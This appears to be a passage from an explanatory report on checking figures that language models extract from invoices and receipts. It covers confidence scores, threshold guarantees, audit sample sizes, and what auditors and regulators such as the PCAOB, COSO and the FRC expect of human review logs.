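A confidence threshold flags a wrong figure for review only if the figure has a low score, and language models often give their mistakes high scores. Jin and colleagues asked two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to extract fields from invoices and advertising orders and score their confidence in each value. In one case, a model gave the sender's name instead of the customer's, with a confidence of 0.953. In another, a model gave the time a document was printed as its issue date, with a confidence of 0.943. Both values were on the page, so the models may have read them correctly but misunderstood what the fields required.

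Jin and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated correct values from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The models' own confidence signals scored between 0.54 and 0.74. Asking the same model five times and counting how often its answers matched was no better, because it often repeated the same mistake.

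They then built a better score that combines whether the text is legible and matches a separate OCR reading, whether the value is where similar documents usually have that field, and whether a second model gives the same answer. This score reached at least 0.90 on every set of documents. It assigned 0.145 to the wrong customer name and 0.083 to the wrong date. The table shows what share of fields the system could accept without review while keeping the error rate among those fields below a target.

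| Documents | Model's stated confidence, 10% target | Combined score, 10% target | Combined score, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1% to 1.6% | 49% | 28% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1% to 7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising orders | 0.1% to 2.9% | 71% | 41% |

This is a large improvement, but even the 5% target allows one accepted field in 20 to be wrong, which is too many for most accounting work. The models got only 52% to 64% of fields right under the study's scoring rules, which partly limited the share accepted. More accurate extraction should allow a company to accept more fields at a stricter target.

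Arithmetic checks added little in this study, because most wrong values were in a valid format and the documents contained few identifiers with built-in check digits. A value's position was much more informative. In the example accounts, position could reveal that a figure came from last year's column if the system had seen similar documents before. It would not reveal a misread unit, because 4,812 appears in the same place whether it means dollars or thousands of dollars. Jin and colleagues also found that position helps least with unfamiliar layouts, so a company should send the first few documents from a new supplier to a person.

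Kumar similarly compares two readings of the same document. One looks for each required field, and the other lists the values in the document without looking for particular fields. Disagreement between the two lowers the score, as do problems such as poor image quality. In the highest band of scores, 99.1% of values were correct, compared with 73.3% overall, so accepting that band without review would still let through about nine wrong values in 1,000.

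Figures that could cause very expensive errors may therefore need independent entry whatever their score.

### Can a company guarantee a maximum error rate?

To set a threshold, a company would normally test the software on documents with known answers and choose the lowest score at which, say, no more than 10% of accepted fields are wrong. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) tested this method on receipts processed by Claude Sonnet 5, repeatedly splitting them at random and using half to choose the threshold and half to test it. The error rate averaged 10.5%, close to the target, but it exceeded 10% in half of the splits. A company that sets a threshold once could easily accept more errors than it intended.

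The main reason was that errors clustered within receipts. If a receipt has an odd layout, the software may get many of its fields wrong, so ten fields from one receipt provide less information than ten fields from ten receipts. Gurram estimated that clustering roughly halved the effective sample size.

Methods that allow for this uncertainty accept far fewer fields. The table shows results for 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, with a target of 10% and 40 random splits.

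| Promise about the error rate | Fields accepted | Average error rate | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 |
| Below 10% with 90% confidence, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
| Below 10% per receipt with 90% confidence, treating receipts as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

The first row used a more sophisticated score than the others, so the stricter guarantees explain only part of the decline. The guarantee in the last row accounts for clustering most realistically, but its method accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

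These receipts were a hard test, because only 49% of the extracted fields counted as correct. The automatic scoring may also have been too strict. When three people independently rechecked 149 accepted fields, they found only two wrong, or 1.3%. Gurram reports that 21% of the values that the automatic scoring marked as errors were correct. That explains only part of the gap between 1.3% and the target, but it suggests that poor reference answers can make a company review more figures than necessary.

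Setting separate thresholds for different groups of fields had mixed results. With a simple score, grouping values by how clearly the software could trace them to the receipt raised the share of values accepted from 12.8% to 21.2%. On a smaller set of easier forms, under a stricter guarantee, a similar grouping lowered the share from 28.0% to 14.9%. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for choosing each threshold, so a company with little test data may do better with one threshold and a separate rule for the fields where errors are most expensive.

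### What happens when reviewers see the score?

Showing a low confidence score seems to make people more careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, people trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence. Choi and Xie saw a similar effect among senior accountants.

The effect is useful if low scores identify the errors. If a wrong figure has a score of 0.95, it could lead a reviewer to spend less time on that figure, although the medical study doesn't show what happens with extracted figures. The software could use the score to decide which figures a person sees, but not display it. Every figure in the review queue would then get the same attention. Reviewers would lose a hint about where to look, so the software could instead give a specific reason for sending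 each figure to them, such as "The two readings disagree" or "No unit found".

### How large an audit does a company need?

Nobody reviews the figures that pass every check and score above the threshold, so a company needs to audit a random sample of them to estimate how many are wrong. The auditor should read each figure from the source without seeing the software's answer.

Finding no errors in the sample doesn't mean there are none. If a share p of the accepted figures is wrong, the probability that n independent checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

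p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true error rate were higher than this, the audit would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Checks with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Lonkar uses the last of these as an example. At 45 seconds a check, 2,995 checks take about 37 hours and cost about $1,500 at $40 an hour. If the audit finds a single error, the company needs about 4,740 checks to support the same claim. The company can spread the checks over several months only if the software stays the same, because an update may change the error rate.

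The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which they rarely are. With clustering like that in Gurram's receipts, the company would need roughly 5,500 to 7,300 checks instead of 2,995. Errors from a supplier's template could cluster more strongly.

Sampling invoices from every supplier can catch errors that a simple random sample misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices from 50 suppliers, the software got all 20 totals from one supplier wrong. A random sample of 50 invoices has about a 36% chance of including none of those 20. Taking one invoice at random from each supplier also requires 50 checks but is certain to include one of the wrong totals. The company can then recheck that supplier's other invoices.

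Sampling accepted figures won't reveal fields that the software left empty. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* recommends monitoring how often each field contains a value. If 90% of invoices normally have a tax amount and the share suddenly drops to 60%, the software has probably started missing tax amounts.

An audit's result also depends on how many errors the auditors catch. Suppose they catch 31% of figures that break a definition, as the participants did in the emissions experiment. If they find no such errors in 2,995 checks, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, three times the rate the audit appears to support. For fields with difficult definitions, a smaller audit by someone who knows the rules may therefore be more informative than a large one by someone who doesn't.

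## When does a confirmation count as a financial control?

A company's external auditor wants to know whether the company's procedures would stop an error large enough to matter. If people confirm extracted figures, the auditor may want to rely on that check. Suppose the log records that J. Smith confirmed an invoice total of $48,120 at 14:02 on 3 March. That entry alone shows only that someone using J. Smith's account clicked a button.

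### Which rules are binding?

US federal law has required public companies to maintain internal accounting controls since the 1970s, according to the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals. At large public companies, auditors must also give an opinion on whether those controls work. They follow *AS 2201*, a binding standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

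The standard binds auditors, but it also affects companies. A company can't describe its controls as effective if it has even one material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through. A private company has no such audit but can still use the same tests.

Other documents only offer advice. PCAOB staff alerts for auditors do not create rules, according to the PCAOB's *Assessing and Responding to Risk in the Current Economic Environment* (2011). COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is voluntary.

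The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers AI tools that audit firms use themselves, not those in their clients' accounts departments. *AI in audit* (2025) states that the FRC will assess firms only against its standards on auditing and quality management, not against that guidance. Both documents are still useful because they describe what the regulator considers a sensible human review.

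### Was the reviewer qualified?

Under AS 2201, an auditor has to establish that the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well. J. Smith's name in the log isn't evidence of either, so the company would also need a record of Smith's role, training and approval limit.

A reviewer's competence depends on the figure being checked. A clerk may be able to check an invoice total but not know which of four dividend figures a lender wants. The emissions experiment found a similar gap between catching wrong digits and catching broken definition rules, so an auditor could reasonably accept the same reviewer for one field and not for another. The FRC advises audit firms to choose reviewers who can recognise the likely errors, and to use specialists where necessary.

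A training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer catches errors. A company that plants test errors could also show the auditor how many of each type the reviewer caught, which would measure competence much more directly. AS 2201 does not require this.

### Could the check catch a material error?

Auditors consider a review precise enough if it would prevent or detect any material error. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents auditors of US public companies, lists factors that affect precision, including how much the reviewer examines at once, how predictable the correct amount is, and how large a difference prompts the reviewer to investigate.

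Suppose an error of $50,000 would be material, and a manager investigates when a month's total spending differs from the budget by more than $100,000. If the software records an $8,000 invoice as $80,000, recorded spending will be $72,000 too high. The error is material, but the manager may never investigate it.

Comparing each figure with its invoice and querying any difference would be precise enough, but the word "confirm" doesn't show that J. Smith did this. Smith may have compared the digits, checked the supplier and currency as well, or only thought that $48,120 looked reasonable. The company needs a written instruction that defines the check, and the log should record which version was in force at the time.

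Small errors can also add up. If the software overstates 20 invoices by $3,000 each, the total error is $60,000. AS 2201 requires auditors to consider whether errors would be material in combination, so a company can't exempt every invoice below $50,000 from careful checking.

Confirming figures is even less useful for finding missing ones. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI system recorded expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense, so there was no figure for anyone to confirm. A comparison of monthly spending caught the omission, but it delayed the accounts and contributed to an adjustment the following month. A company therefore needs a separate check for completeness, even if a person confirms every displayed figure.

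### What shows that someone looked?

According to the Center for Audit Quality, verifying that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence" by itself. The same applies to a logged click, since it is an electronic sign-off.

AS 2201 ranks four ways to test a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. For J. Smith's check, they would be:

| Test | What the auditor does | Limitation |
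|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks Smith how the check works | Smith may describe the procedure without following it |
| Observation | Watches Smith check some invoices | Smith may take more care than usual |
| Inspection | Examines the log and the saved invoices | The log may not show what Smith compared |
| Re-performance | Checks the same invoices independently | Most of the suggestions were probably right anyway |

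Inquiry alone, meaning asking people whether they performed a control, is never sufficient evidence that it works. Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check, is much better, but when the software is accurate, a sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the reviewer checked the figures. Suppose the software gets 2% of figures wrong and the auditor checks 25 that a reviewer confirmed. If the reviewer accepted everything without looking, the auditor would still have about a 60% chance of finding no errors. If the reviewer caught 70% of errors and introduced none, the chance would be about 86%.

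The auditor therefore learns little about Smith from a clean sample. The auditor would learn more from seeing what Smith did with suggestions known to be wrong, including planted ones.

Auditors had trouble testing management reviews before current AI systems existed. A PCAOB alert (2013) listed management review controls among the areas where its inspection reports had frequently cited significant deficiencies.

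COSO distinguishes between relying on AI and using it as an aid. In its example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries using only the AI's output is relying on AI, while one who repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, and documents the work, is using it as an aid. By the same reasoning, J. Smith relied on AI if Smith looked only at the suggested $48,120, but not if Smith found the total on the invoice, though the log entry is identical in both cases.

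When a company relies on AI for a financial control, COSO expects it to keep the prompt, settings, model version and an explanation of how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. COSO accepts proportionately less evidence when a person repeats the work. The FRC takes a similar view of auditors' own research tools. If an auditor checks all of a tool's output against the cited sources, the firm may not need to document as much about the tool.

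A company can therefore prove either that people read the source or that the software is reliable enough to need less review. The FRC's 2026 guidance describes an invented firm that does both, for different tasks. When AI summarises board minutes, the firm requires an auditor to read the minutes too. When AI selects high-risk contracts for testing, the firm relies on its earlier tests of the tool instead of reviewing each selection, and the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the client.

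Good test results could therefore be stronger evidence than thousands of confirmation clicks, if the test documents resemble the real ones. But the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which examined how audit firms approve automated tools, found that the six largest UK firms did no formal monitoring to quantify how these tools affected audit quality. Caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025) reported this finding.

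### What happened to the exceptions?

An exception is a figure that fails a check or that a reviewer questions. If the log records only the final value, a corrected figure looks the same as one that was right from the start. The company should keep the original suggestion, the corrected value, the reason for the change and the name of the person who resolved the exception.

Finding the cause of an error matters as much as correcting it. In another COSO example, a company uses AI to extract discount terms from suppliers' contracts. One supplier's new template used unfamiliar wording, which the software read as "no discount". The team began flagging new templates automatically and checking the software's accuracy across all active suppliers every quarter. Correcting only the first contract would have left the same error in any other contracts that used the template.

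Recording the software version makes this kind of search easier. COSO also describes a legal team whose monitoring found that a supplier's update had made text recognition worse. The team restored the old version within 24 hours. A team that had recorded the version for every extraction could also find the documents processed with the update and check them again.

If the rules require Smith to open each invoice, and the log shows three confirmations without an open invoice, those are deviations from the control even if all three figures were right. AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider how deviations affect the risk and whether the control still works, but it doesn't require a perfect record. A few isolated lapses in a year may be tolerable, but three in a sample of 25 would be much more worrying.

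### Could one person control the whole process?

Companies usually separate the person who prepares an entry from the person who approves it, so that one employee can't make a mistake or commit fraud unnoticed. When software prepares the figure, someone may count the software as the preparer and the employee who confirms it as the approver, but then only one person is involved.

COSO recommends separating the people who configure AI from those who approve its output. Otherwise, an employee could lower the confidence threshold for automatic acceptance from 0.95 to 0.70 and allow more figures to bypass review. In COSO's example of software that posts accounting entries automatically, any change to the threshold needs approval from several people, a log entry and a sample check afterwards.

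One person could confirm an invoice's amount, another approve the payment, and a third control the software's settings. The log should identify all three. Experiments on second approvers suggest that a second approval adds little protection if the approver sees only the first person's answer. Small companies may not have enough staff to divide the tasks this way, and AS 2201 allows them to use alternative controls if these work. For example, an owner might compare a selection of paid invoices with the bank statement.

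### What should the log contain?

Here is how J. Smith's confirmation might look with enough detail for an auditor to test it.

| Question | Simple log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked the figure? | J. Smith | J. Smith, trained invoice clerk, approval limit $50,000 |
| What did the software suggest? | $48,120 | 48,120 US dollars, confidence 0.93, with the model version and settings |
| Where did it come from? | Not recorded | "Total due", page 2 of the saved invoice |
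| What did the reviewer do? | Clicked "confirm" | Selected the total and currency on the page before seeing the suggestion |
| Which instruction applied? | Not recorded | Invoice checks, version 3 |
| Was there an exception? | Not recorded | No purchase order found; the buyer supplied it on 4 March |
| Who approved the payment? | Not recorded | A. Jones, who cannot change the software's settings |

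Software can record most of these details automatically. Having Smith find the total before seeing the suggestion takes the most work, so a company may want to require this only for figures that, alone or together, could cause a material error.

The fuller log still can't show how carefully Smith read the page, and the emissions experiment suggests that a timer wouldn't either. Asking Smith to select the total provides better evidence because Smith could select the wrong figure.

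COSO warns that excessive documentation can undermine the efficiency AI was meant to bring, and the FRC warns that it takes time away from work that does more for audit quality.

### Does EU law require reviewers to resist automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

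Awareness alone may not achieve much. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had trained in evaluating AI output, but its errors still lowered their scores. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions. Article 14 has no such rule for financial figures.

Reading supplier invoices or company accounts is probably not a high-risk use under the Act. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, so a lender that extracts income from payslips needs to consider how the figure affects its decision. Article 14 does not require human oversight of tools outside the high-risk category, although accounting and audit rules may still apply.

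Article 14 does not yet apply to any high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

The FRC's guidance also briefly discusses automation bias. A critic quoted in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* was disappointed that the subject got only one paragraph, though the guidance returns to it several times, mainly to tell firms to train staff and reviewers to be aware of it. The more useful advice may be that reviewers should sometimes form their own view and compare the AI's output with it. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) makes clear that firms remain accountable for the audit whatever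 method they choose.

### How would a failed control become public?

Under AS 2201, restating published accounts to correct a material error is a sign of a material weakness in a company's controls. But a weakness can exist before any error occurs, because its severity depends on the errors the controls could let through. An auditor could therefore find a material weakness in a company's confirmation process even if every figure in its accounts was right.

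COSO's case examples illustrate how controls can fail, but they name no companies and give no amounts, so they are not documented public cases. Citigroup's mistaken credit of $81 trillion is a public example of a failed approval, but it did not involve AI.

Outsiders might also find it hard to tell that an AI extraction error caused a restatement. A company could announce that it had overstated its revenue without explaining that software had misread a unit and a reviewer had clicked "confirm".
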